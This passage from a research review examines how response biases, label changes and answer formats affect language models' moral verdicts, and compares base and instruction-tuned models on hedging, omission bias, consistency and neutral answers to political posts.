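Huang also measured each model's stance with graded ratings, which don't require a choice between two words. The model rated how acceptable each course of action was, from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. The study used 24 versions of these questions, varying the scale, its direction, the wording and which course the model rated. Huang converted all the ratings to a 0 to 1 scale, then subtracted the average for the rule-keeping course from the average for the rule-breaking one. The difference, θ, ranges from −1 to 1. Estimates from equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21, while the biases in the yes/no answers reached about 0.9.

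Comparing θ with the yes/no answers shows when response bias matters most. Huang fitted this formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

The function σ converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The strength of the bias is m, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting to endorsing as its stance changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. For a model with a clear stance, θ = 0.8, p₊ is 0.99 and p₋ is 0.95, so b is only 0.04. With a weak stance, θ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.82 and 0.38, so b is 0.44, about ten times as large even though m is the same.

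Response bias should therefore affect a model's answers less in clear-cut scenarios, if the model has learned to judge them. A base model whose answers depend only weakly on the scenario could still have a large bias, even in cases everyone finds obvious. Huang's ten models were all tuned, so the study can't show whether base models have the same biases. But calculating z and b takes only two probabilities, so a researcher can do it for both the base and tuned models in a matched pair.

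The final check removed the answer options. The models stated their decisions in free text, and judge models from two companies classified each reply as choosing the rule-breaking course, the rule-keeping one or neither. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored and never assigned opposite verdicts to the same reply. The free-text verdicts matched the graded ratings well, with a median correlation of 0.87 across model settings.

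That agreement is less reassuring for a study of hedging, because all 159 disagreements were about whether the model had committed to a verdict, not which verdict it gave. At least one judge found no verdict in about 560 of the 23,035 replies, and the judges disagreed on more than a quarter of those.

Huang reports that 97.5% of the replies committed to a verdict. The instructions encouraged a decision, so this figure doesn't show how often the models would hedge without that encouragement. One of the 12 prompts began "You must decide" and asked for a single course of action. The result shows that these models could reach a verdict on difficult dilemmas when instructed to.

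### Changes of label and format

Arbitrary labels can affect answers as much as the words "yes" and "no" can. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier study of whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. They gave 50,000 pairs of outcomes, labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2", to the chat version of Llama 2 7B. When they changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose (B) or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. When they swapped the original labels, it strongly favored "Case 1" whichever outcome it labeled.

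The original dataset made this worse because characteristics such as age were split unevenly between the two labels. A preference for a label could therefore look like a preference for sparing a certain kind of person. Once Oh and Demberg balanced the data, some models showed no significant preference on several of these characteristics. The models did much better on scenarios without a moral dilemma, where their accuracy stayed high across prompts. This fits Huang's finding that response bias matters most when a model's stance is weak.

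The invalid answers are especially relevant to hedging. With the original labels, the Llama model gave no valid choice for about 20% of the pairs. It typically wrote that it could not choose because both cases involved people dying. Oh and Demberg considered this a good response in principle but excluded it because they could not measure preferences without a choice.

Graded ratings can differ from yes/no answers even when the labels are balanced. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five tuned models imitate survey respondents and judge 210 value statements. The models supported 74.5% of the statements when any rating above the midpoint counted as support, but only 60.7% when they answered yes or no. With numbers in place of the words, support was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the numbers were reversed. Both figures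 are below 74.5%, so a bias against the word "yes" can't explain the whole drop.

Part of the drop may come from how ratings were converted. A rating of 6 out of 10 counts as support, but someone with such a mild opinion could reasonably answer "no" when forced to choose. A separate test gave clearer evidence of a bias toward "no". The models judged whether headlines were positive or negative. When they answered with neutral letters, they called 24.6% of the headlines positive. When they were asked whether a headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive, the figure rose to 59.3%.

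Moving from a structured question to free text can change even more verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* tested four tuned models on dilemmas from the Reddit forum about bad behavior. Minor edits to a story changed 7.5% of verdicts, within the models' normal variation between runs. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8%, and moving the instructions to the system prompt changed 22.5%. Giving the models only the story, with no instructions, changed 55.0%.

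A judge model classified 21.0% of the free-text replies as giving no verdict, compared with 0.2% and 2.0% for the two altered versions of the structured prompt. Not all of these were hedges in the sense used here, since the category included replies that gave only practical advice, and nobody had told the models to give a verdict. Some of the changed verdicts may also be judging errors. Two people who labeled a sample of the replies agreed on 66.1% of them when using all five categories, and on 88.7% when deciding only whether the reply blamed the narrator.

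### Why consistent answers do not rule out hedging

A tuned model may give the same forced answer almost every time and still hedge when the prompt allows it. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 2,262 requests for advice on personal and workplace problems. In one, a manager whose team is frightened asks whether to admit being just as afraid. Ten people chose the better action in each scenario, and each model answered each scenario 20 times. Even where people split evenly, the average model gave its preferred answer more than 91% of the time.

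The researchers had forbidden the models to avoid a recommendation or recommend both actions, because most models often gave neutral replies without this rule. The high self-agreement therefore shows only how consistently the models choose when they have to. Consistent choices could also be wrong. In scenarios where at least eight of the ten people agreed, even some of the strongest models favored the opposite action 15 to 20% of the time.

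The researchers also found by hand that models that gave neutral replies often still had an inclination that a user could draw out. This suggests following up with a balanced set of forced choices when a model hedges on a scenario in free text. If the model consistently picks the same action, with z close to 1 or −1 and b close to 0, it can evidently reach a verdict that it doesn't give by default. If z is near 0, the hedge may reflect the lack of a stable preference.

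Tuning may also make models give the same answer repeatedly for reasons unrelated to conviction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to choose between two options at random, with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. It chose A in all 200 trials. When they asked it to describe the probabilities instead, it gave 70% and 30%.

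They also compared the base and tuned versions of three models, measuring how far each version's choices were from the requested proportions, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the greatest possible difference. The average distance rose from 0.19 in the base version to 0.34 in the tuned one for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The tuned versions were worse at varying their answers when told to, so more uniform moral answers from a tuned model don't by themselves show that it has firmer moral views than its base version.

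### Labeling free text, including incoherent replies

Of the three readouts, only free text can show hedging directly, but scoring it requires rules about what counts as an answer. Base models produce most of the difficult cases. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) found that they gave a much larger share of invalid survey responses than tuned models, even though the base models' prompt ended with "My response number is" to encourage valid answers. Human respondents gave invalid answers less than 1% of the time.

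The researcher should first decide where the answer ends and then decide whether it addresses the question. The table applies the hedging score's labels to invented continuations of the question about the beaten child.

| Continuation | Label |
|---|---|
| "Yes. He was four." A new exam question follows. | Plain verdict, ignoring the new question |
| Two more survey questions and no answer | Failure to address the question |
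| A story in which the boy's uncle laughs about the beating | Failure to address the question, because a character's attitude is not an answer |
| Three forum users who reply "yes", "no" and "it depends" | Plain verdict, using only the first user's reply |
| "Yes, it was wrong. No, it was not wrong." | Failure to address the question, with a note that the reply contradicts itself |
| "Some parents would say so and others would not." | No verdict |

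The forum example is easy to mislabel because, taken as a whole, it resembles a tuned model's survey of perspectives, even though it contains three speakers, two of whom take a side. Scoring only the first reply limits the label to one speaker's answer. If the first user had written "it depends", the label would be "no verdict".

Incoherent replies should not count as hedges, but leaving them out can distort the result. Suppose a base model addresses the question in 120 of 200 samples and hedges by giving no verdict in 6 of those, a rate of 5%. If it had addressed the question in the other 80 too, its rate could be anywhere from 3%, if it hedged in none of them, to 43%, if it hedged in all of them. A tuned model that addresses every question and hedges in 20% of its replies might therefore hedge more or less than the base model would if it always answered. Reporting this range shows how much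 the comparison depends on the missing answers.

A reply's label should reflect its final position. Taubenfeld and colleagues instruct their judge to do this: if a reply discusses both actions but ends in favor of one, it counts as choosing that one. However, their remaining category combines neutral replies, refusals and suggestions of a third action. A study of hedging should separate these, because a reply that recommends neither listed action but firmly proposes a third does give a verdict.

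### Validating a judge model

A judge model needs testing on the kinds of replies it will label. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of matching written answers to survey options. Searching for fixed strings was right 55% of the time, and a small language model without examples was right 35% of the time. The same model reached 72% with four examples and 99% after training on 1,000 labeled replies. Current models are much better judges, but these differences show how much accuracy can depend on the method. The 99% figure applies only to replies from the tuned models that supplied the training data, so it might not hold for a base model's forum threads.

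When hedges are rare, a small random sample contains too few to test how well a judge recognizes them. Taubenfeld and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions against manual labels, and all of them matched. But the judge found no clear choice in only about 4% of replies overall, so a random sample of 100 would typically include about four such replies. The check could show that the judge recognizes which action a model recommends, but not how well it recognizes a hedge.

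Huang used a harder test set of 120 replies, many of them borderline. When a person and either of two judges both found a verdict, they agreed on its direction at least 98.8% of the time. On whether the reply committed to a verdict at all, the person agreed with one judge in 87.9% of cases and with the other in 78.3%. A study of hedging should report agreement on whether replies commit to a verdict, since a single overall figure can obscure it.

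The validation set should contain many hedges, caveated verdicts and incoherent replies from both the base and tuned models. At least two people should label it without knowing which model wrote each reply or whether the scenario was clear-cut. If they often disagree, the researcher should revise the category definitions before measuring the judge's accuracy. The researcher should also withhold the model's identity and the scenario type from the judge, and check that its labels stay the same when the order of the categories changes.

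The researcher can then estimate two error rates for each model: the share of real hedges that the judge catches, c, and the share of other replies that it wrongly labels as hedges, f. These give a corrected hedging rate:

Corrected rate = (observed rate − f) / (c − f)

Suppose both versions of a model really hedge in 10% of replies, and the judge catches 90% of hedges from each. It also wrongly marks some replies without hedging as hedged: 2% of them for the tuned model, but 10% for the base model, whose text is harder to follow. The observed rates will be 10.8% for the tuned model and 18% for the base model, a difference due entirely to the judge's errors. Correcting for those errors gives 10% for both.

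The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. If a judge wrongly flags 2 of 100 firm verdicts in the validation set as hedged, its true error rate on firm verdicts could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7%. On clear-cut scenarios, where a model may hedge in only a few percent of replies, that uncertainty could be larger than the effect. The validation set therefore needs several hundred firm verdicts from each version of the model.

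## What base and tuned pairs show on moral questions

A direct test of where hedging comes from would give clear-cut moral scenarios to a base model and its tuned version, let both answer in free text, and count how many replies give no verdict. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 found no study that does all of this. The comparisons below measure related behavior, such as whether models prefer inaction or how consistent they are when forced to answer.

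Several studies include most of the test but not all of it. Shaw and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant stories used clear-cut scenarios and three matched pairs, but counted only the letters "A" and "B". Javed and colleagues counted hedges in free text about human rights, but tested only tuned models. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used 587 clear-cut and 680 ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios to test a small model after extra reinforcement learning. It measured whether verdicts changed with the order of the options. Its "Base" is the model before that extra training and may not be a pretrained model.

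Reblitz-Richardson also tested matched pairs on scenarios that are close to settled cases, since one option breaks a norm by design. Claude and GPT each wrote half of the scenarios and judged the other's. The judging model picked the intended option in 262 of 288 cases and a neutral option, such as asking for more time, in 23 of the other 26, so it almost never defended breaking the norm. But the answer format left no room for hedging. The tuned Olmo 3 was told to reply with only a letter, and 99.97% of its 10,240 replies gave a usable answer.

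Nobody has run the full test, perhaps because base models are hard to score. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* studied the effects of post-training using only tuned versions of Olmo, on the grounds that reliable evaluation requires a model that follows instructions consistently. That is reasonable for a study that needs structured answers, but it leaves out the base models, which could show what post-training changed.

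### Omission bias and yes-no bias

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) makes the most direct claim that post-training changes moral answers. It studies two biases. Omission bias is a preference for letting harm happen over causing equal harm by acting. Yes-no bias is a tendency to favor either "yes" or "no", regardless of what that answer means for the outcome.

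The two are easy to confuse because "no" usually means doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a badly injured deer whose suffering your friend can end by killing it. The first two questions in the table follow this example, and the other two are invented to reverse the meaning of "yes".

| Situation and question | Model that prefers inaction | Model that prefers the word "no" | Model that prefers euthanasia |
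|---|---|---|---|
| The friend is waiting for you. Will you have your friend euthanize the deer? | No | No | Yes |
| The friend is about to act. Will you stop your friend? | No | No | No |
| The friend is waiting for you. Will you leave the deer alone? | Yes | No | No |
| The friend is about to act. Will you let your friend go ahead? | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two questions show whether a model chooses the same outcome both times. The model that favors euthanasia does, while the model that favors inaction accepts opposite outcomes. But a model biased toward answering "no" gives the same two answers as the one that favors inaction, and only the reworded questions distinguish the two.

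Cheung and colleagues began with 285 people from a representative U.S. sample and four tuned models: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models either gave advice or imitated a participant. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes the 22 scenarios. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow a medically assisted suicide or report unethical practices at work. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

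In the second group of scenarios, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they usually endorsed doing nothing, more often than people did. According to Dolan, this happened whether or not acting would break a moral rule, so strict rule-following does not explain it.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, on questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none.

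The next two studies, both preregistered, tested whether the wording was responsible. Cheung and colleagues recruited 474 new participants and rewrote the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions. The preference for inaction remained, but most models also leaned toward "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper, names GPT-4o as the exception.

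The third study, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum. In one, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. A model might answer "no" when asked if you should leave the call to help, and "no" again when asked if you should stay on the call instead. Rewording the question like this shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

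The last study compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the biases: the pretrained model, the chat version, and Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that the chat version showed strong omission and yes-no biases and the other two did not. According to the paper's abstract, the biases "likely arise" from fine-tuning for chatbot use. Maier went further in an interview with Dolan, saying that efforts to align the model had caused them. The abstract's wording fits the evidence better.

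### What the Llama comparison can support

The pretrained model may have lacked both biases because it weighed the dilemmas evenly, or because its answers hardly depended on them. A model that answers "yes" half the time to all four questions about the deer shows no omission bias and no yes-no bias, but its answers also express no position on the deer. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B behaved much like this in Haller and colleagues' political study.

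In *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024), a study of two-player games, the base version of Llama 3 8B mainly followed the order in which the prompt listed the actions. If a researcher balances the order, a model like that will seem to have no moral leaning. Fine-tuning weakened the biases on average in the same study, so tuning does not always make a model's choices more biased.

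Researchers can check for this by including easy cases. If the pretrained model reliably answers that the lifeguard should stay at the post but shows no preference for inaction in hard cases, its lack of bias is informative. If its answers split evenly on the lifeguard case too, the same training may have given the chat version both its biases and its ability to answer the question.

Centaur strengthens the case that the biases come from post-training. It was also fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone does not produce the biases, and the content of the training must matter. Centaur was trained on people's choices in experiments, which should have taught it to use the details of a question. Its result is therefore less likely than the pretrained model's to be due to an inability to engage with the dilemmas.

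Still, Centaur's results don't show that the biases were absent before fine-tuning. People have little yes-no bias, so training on their choices could have removed a hidden bias in the pretrained model. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data, they found that a bias can take its direction from pretraining even if it appears only after fine-tuning.

Format could also explain the result. If the chat version answered inside its chat template while Centaur and the pretrained model continued plain text, the only biased version was also the only one in a chat format. Comparing it with Centaur would not rule this out, because Centaur would share the pretrained model's format. If the chat version still showed both biases in plain text, the template could not be the cause.

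Even if post-training caused the biases in Llama 3.1, their size may be very different in other models. Lee and colleagues measured how often eight tuned models chose inaction in both versions of a scenario, using 218 pairs built from ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios. The rate was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B but 11.0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose inaction in both versions only 6.3% of the time, and action in both 22.7% of the time. Lee and colleagues also argue that 13 dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates of individual models. But in their own benchmark, "no" means inaction in both versions, as in the first two questions about the deer, so some of the measured omission bias may be a preference for the word "no".

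To choose scenarios, they had a language model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher, including a utilitarian and a Kantian, and kept the scenarios in which at least two consistently favored opposite outcomes. The eight models showed omission bias in about 30% of these scenarios, compared with about 12% of an equally large sample of rejected scenarios. If the bias is weaker where moral theories don't conflict, it should be weaker still in clear-cut cases. This is an extrapolation, since even the rejected scenarios came from MoralChoice's ambiguous set, but it fits Huang's finding that response bias matters less when a model has a clear stance.

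Both biases differ from hedging because they produce verdicts. "Do not intervene" would be a firm but wrong verdict if a parent were about to beat a child. A bias toward answering "no" also produces a verdict each time, even if the verdicts contradict each other. Training could still link these biases to hedging, since raters who like cautious replies could reward both inaction and neutrality, but Cheung and colleagues did not test whether models with more omission bias also hedge more.

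### Consistency without conviction

An older result seems to show that post-training makes moral views less stable. Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics, some controversial, such as euthanasia, and others not, such as Thanksgiving in the United States. Each topic had several related questions. Someone who says euthanasia is morally acceptable will often, though not always, say it should be legal.

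The researchers read the probabilities of the option letters and converted them into support for or opposition to the topic. They then measured how far apart the answers to related questions were, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Here P and Q are two sets of answer probabilities, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which MoralChoice also uses. For each topic, Moore and colleagues found the distribution closest to all the answers, then averaged their distances from it. Identical answers score 0, and complete reversals between two possible stances score at most about 0.46.

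On this measure, the base version of Llama 3 70B was about 60% more consistent within topics than the tuned version. Base models were about equally consistent on every topic. Tuned models varied by topic, as did the 84 people who answered the same kind of questions, and both were less consistent on euthanasia than on women's rights.

Flat probabilities could produce the base models' result. The table compares three invented models on two questions about one topic. The scores use the square root of the divergence, which reproduces the paper's maximum of 0.46.

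| Invented model | Support on one question | Support on the other | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, keeps its position | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Firm, changes sides | 90% | 10% | 0.32 |
| Nearly flat, changes sides | 55% | 45% | 0.04 |

The last two models both switch from support to opposition, but the one that barely favors either side scores as almost perfectly consistent. A model can score high on this measure either because its view is stable or because it has hardly any view.

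Flat probabilities are a plausible explanation because the base models were equally consistent on every topic, as a model that barely used the questions would be. A base model that understood the questions would probably vary more on euthanasia than on women's rights, since people do and it learned from their writing. A habit of saying "yes" fits less well because it would often make a model look inconsistent. On the controversial U.S. questions, "yes" means support only 65% of the time. A preference for one position in the list is also unlikely in Llama 3 70B, because Moore and colleagues saw that problem mainly in smaller models.

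This doesn't prove that the base probabilities were flat, but the uncontroversial topics offer a way to check. If a base model strongly supports Thanksgiving but stays near 50% on euthanasia, it is responding to the content of the questions, and its consistency would be worth taking seriously. If it is near 50% on both, the 60% figure is weak evidence about its values.

The tuned models' behavior is more relevant to hedging. Their answers were more consistent on topics where people's answers were more consistent, as they should be if the models distinguish settled from disputed questions. Post-training had not made them equally inconsistent on every topic. But the models had to choose an option, so the test can't show whether they would have hedged about women's rights in free text.

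### Value conflicts answered in free text

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, mainly studied ten tuned models, but they also compared free-form responses from the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B. They wrote 36 scenario templates that set the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic human values against one another. In one conflict, between power and universalism, a country plans a dam or canal that will give it control of a region but devastate the countries downstream.

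A few of the conflicts are close to clear-cut. In one, an athlete about to break a world record sees a rival collapse and would lose the record by stopping to help. The neutral prompt asks what the people involved should do and why. A model could answer with a plain verdict or a list of considerations, so the question is well suited to a study of hedging.

GPT-4o rated how closely each reply resembled the views of someone guided by a given value, from 1 to 6, and how far it defended or rejected that value, from −2 to 2. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen both changed their answers when the prompt assigned them a role that favored one side. So the model adapted its values to the prompt even before instruction tuning, as one would expect from a model that has learned to write as many characters.

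The base and tuned versions differed more under the pressure prompt, which describes an emergency and requires an immediate choice with no compromise. The table shows how much each value's relative priority changed from the neutral prompt.

| Value | Change in the base model | Change in the tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Power | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | +0.30 | −0.96 |
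| Conformity | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Instruction tuning may have given the model steadier priorities, but the prompt's genre could also explain part of the difference. The prompt begins with an urgent update from a commander and describes the model as the only one who can act. A base model may continue this as a thriller in which the commander seizes control, while a tuned model answers as an assistant even when the prompt reads like fiction.

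When the prompt invited criticism of a value, the base model's average score was −0.67 for power and +0.15 for universalism. The tuned model's averages were further from the neutral midpoint, at −1.35 and +0.58. This appears to bear on hedging, since the tuned model may have taken clearer positions. The base model's averages could also be closer to zero because its firm replies cancelled out, or because the judge rated replies that never addressed the question as neutral.

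Relabeling the existing replies would settle this for one pair. In the main study's design, each model gives 180 replies to the neutral prompt, from five versions of each template. Researchers could ask people which of the 36 conflicts are clear-cut, then give each reply one of the hedging score's labels. The sample would be small, and the prompts would still need testing in both formats. Zhang and colleagues call their comparison exploratory and caution that a single pair cannot support a general claim about what tuning does.

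### Model families change in different directions

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) shows why comparing one base and tuned pair is not enough. Its scenarios set a local custom against a personal preference. For example, a guest at a dinner in India can wait for the host or start while the food is hot. The model must choose between following the custom and allowing the preference, and the researchers randomized the order of the options.

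After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B allowed personal preferences much more often, and Qwen3 4B did so slightly more often. The DeepSeek and Mistral models, each with about seven billion parameters, instead followed customs more, and Mistral changed more than DeepSeek. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for respectful behavior may favor customs, while training for helpfulness may favor what the user wants.

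Weak base models could produce the same pattern. If each base model chose almost at random, it had no preference for tuning to change, and the different directions would show only which option each tuned model prefers. In either case, the developers' tuning recipes led to different results. The scenarios have no correct answer, and people in the study's human survey agreed least when judging their own cultures, so a firm choice here is no better than an undecided one.

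The effects of tuning measured inside the models also vary. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* found that moral categories were already present after pretraining and that post-training altered them selectively and differently in each model family. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly attention heads, the components that pass information between words, affected the output on pairs of moral sentences. Tuning reduced the total effect by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and by 46% in Qwen2.5-3B. Among larger models, the effect fell by 14% in Llama-3.1-8B but rose by 13% in Qwen2.5-7B and 20% in Qwen2.5-14B. Each head's share of the effect barely changed.

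A weaker internal effect may not lead to a weaker verdict, since later parts of the model can amplify the effect or not use it. These results are mostly evidence against the idea that post-training removes a model's sensitivity to moral content. If a tuned model hedges about the beaten child, the more likely cause is how it turns what it has learned into a reply.

Averages can also hide these differences between families. If tuning makes two families hedge 20 points more and two others 20 points less, the average change is zero, although every family changed. An average would also obscure the split in Reblitz-Richardson's results, where the tuned Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 measurably acted against their own judgment, while Qwen2.5-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B did not. The DailyDilemmas check showed a different kind of change, in which a tuned Llama favored joy and optimism. Researchers should report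 every matched pair separately and should not assume that a Llama result, such as Cheung and colleagues', holds for other families.

### An informal test of base models alone

*Are base models aligned by default?*, one person's informal weekend experiment, tested whether Qwen3 base models of five sizes take moral positions without any tuning. Each of 28 prompts described a request to an AI agent, such as drafting an email that impersonates a bank to steal passwords, and ended with "I would choose to". The experiment added up the probabilities of next words that suggest refusing, such as "refuse" and "decline", and did the same for words that suggest helping, such as "write" and "draft".

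| Base model | Probability of refusing words | Probability of helping words | Refusing share, averaged over prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2% | 15.0% | 4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.2% | 10.7% | 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.0% | 6.9% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.9% | 3.4% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.5% | 3.5% | 76% |

The refusing share was higher in larger models and changed more when the prompt described the speaker. With "As a moral person" before the unfinished sentence, the 14B model's refusing share was 81 points higher than with "As an immoral person", compared with 4 points for the smallest model. The larger base models evidently distinguished the two characters, and without a description they wrote more like the moral one.

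The refusing share leaves out most of what the models might have written. In the 14B model, the listed words had only 15% of the probability. One prompt asked the model to reword a colleague's article so that someone else could submit it as original work. The model's refusing share was 100%, but the listed words made up only about 1% of the probability of its 20 most likely continuations. Colons and blanks were far more likely, as if the prompt were a worksheet. The model may have been about to offer a list of choices, even though its score indicated a firm refusal.

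The prompts also mention "a user", which suggests a chatbot. Qwen's developers have put instruction data and model-written text into earlier base models, so the larger models may have been imitating an assistant's refusals rather than applying morals learned from people. The author acknowledges that it is unclear what it would mean for a base model to have values or act at all. Even so, the experiment is some evidence that base models do not treat obviously harmful conduct as an open question. A better experiment would include a question about whether the conduct was wrong, give the same prompts to the tuned models, and score complete replies.

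The table compares the main studies by how much they reveal about hedging on clear-cut cases.

| Study | Models compared | Scenarios | Answer format | Outcome measured | Bearing on hedging over clear-cut cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheung and colleagues | Llama 3.1: pretrained, chat version and Centaur | Moral dilemmas | Yes/no questions | Omission bias and yes-no bias | Indirect: chat tuning may add a pull toward inaction and "no", but both give verdicts |
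| Moore and colleagues | Base and tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Yi | Controversial and uncontroversial topics | Mainly option-letter probabilities | Consistency between related questions | Weak: a base model with almost no view can score as consistent |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base and tuned Qwen2.5-32B | Value conflicts, a few nearly clear-cut | Free text | Support for each value | Potentially direct, if researchers relabel the replies for hedging |
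| Borah and colleagues | Base and tuned Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral | Customs against personal preferences | Forced choice | Share of choices that follow the custom | Indirect: the effect of tuning differs by family |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Base and tuned Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 | One option breaks a norm by design | Lettered options | Norm-breaking when acting and when judging | Near-settled cases, but the measure does not separate neutral choices from good ones |
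| Shaw and colleagues | Base and tuned Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 | Clear-cut and ambiguous, with irrelevant stories | Probabilities of "A" and "B" | Preference for the rule-following action | The right scenarios and pairs, but hedges cannot appear |
| *Are base models aligned by default?* | Qwen3 base models only | Mostly harmful requests to an AI agent | Next word | Refusing words against helping words | Suggestive: larger base models lean toward refusing, with no tuned models to compare |

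## What base and tuned pairs show about neutral answers on political questions

Most of the moral comparisons gave matched base and tuned models no way to stay neutral. Research on whether chatbots take political sides partly fills this gap, because some studies offered a neutral answer or let the models write freely. These studies can show whether neutral answers become more common after tuning. The drawback is that on political topics such as abortion or taxes, a neutral answer may be what the developer wanted, and many users would want it too.

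### Neutral labels on politicians' posts

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) give the most direct count. They collected 4,600 posts from X by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 from the ruling side and 100 from the opposition in each country. They removed greetings and holiday messages and used a small language model to keep only posts likely to cause disagreement.

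Each model answered seven prompts about a post. Five were multiple-choice and asked whether the model was aligned with the post's viewpoint, favored it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it or supported it. For these, the model summed up the post's stance, then chose a label and gave a reason. The four labels amounted to support, oppose, neutral and not sure. "Neutral" meant the post was clear but the model was neither for nor against it, while "not sure" meant the post was too vague to judge. The other two prompts asked for a reply to the post or a comment to publish with it, and a second model assigned the label.

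For three matched pairs, the researchers compared the answers before and after tuning.

| Model | Neutral answers | Agreement across prompts | Agreement without "neutral" and "not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, base | 3.1% | 60.8% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, tuned | 22.1% | 49.5% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 11.4% | 61.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 5.1% | 56.5% | 63.0% |
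| Qwen2.5 14B, tuned | 16.2% | 54.2% | 70.3% |

Neutral answers rose in all three families, by 11 to 19 percentage points. These figures cover only the five multiple-choice prompts, so they measure how often a model picks a neutral label from a list, not how often it hedges in its own words. The two open-ended prompts would have been a poor test of hedging because they included an instruction to express a clear opinion.

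The tuned models' neutrality also depended on the prompt's wording. Tuning lowered Gemma's agreement across prompts by 11 points, but the drop disappears when the two uncommitted labels are left out. So when the prompt changed, Gemma mostly switched between taking a side and taking none, and seldom between support and opposition. Across all the models in the main study, few neutral stances stayed neutral when the prompting method changed. Some neutral answers were reasonable. One model labeled a post neutral that promised only that Labour would make Britain better off, explaining that it contained no specific policy.

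### What the base models' low figures may hide

Osman and colleagues do not report checking whether the base models understood the task, which was demanding. The prompts were system instructions, which a base model has not learned to treat differently from other text, and they required an answer in JSON with three fields. All five multiple-choice prompts also listed the supporting label first and the neutral label third. A base model that always copied the first label would never be neutral, and its answers would agree perfectly across prompts. The base models' agreement was well below perfect, so they were not doing this every time, but a weaker tendency to choose the first label would still have lowered their neutral counts.

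Llama's zero is misleading for another reason. Its base version gave no neutral answers, yet its agreement rose by 13 points when the researchers left out "neutral" and "not sure", and only "not sure" answers can explain that rise. Leaving out both labels raised the tuned version's agreement by a similar 12 points. Agreement can't be converted directly into a share of answers, but the base model may have declined to take a side fairly often by answering "not sure". Tuning could then have changed "not sure" into "neutral" without making Llama much less willing to take a side.

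A no-verdict rate should include both labels. Researchers could calculate that rate from the same data, along with the share of base-model replies that contained a usable label. Until someone reports those numbers, the Gemma result is the strongest of the three because it shows the largest increase, and the Llama result is the weakest.

### One-sided continuations and balanced lists

Tam gave 84 sentence openings to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and let both continue freely. Some openings were about contested policy, such as "Medicare for All would", and others were about history, science or everyday life.

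The base version often continued in a partisan voice, sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative. It wrote that abortion access should be a right, and that Medicare for All would be a disaster. After "The ACLU fights for", it wrote as "we", as if the civil-liberties group had written the text. After an opening about the conservative Heritage Foundation, it listed that organization's principles approvingly. A model that continues whatever document the opening resembles would be expected to do this.

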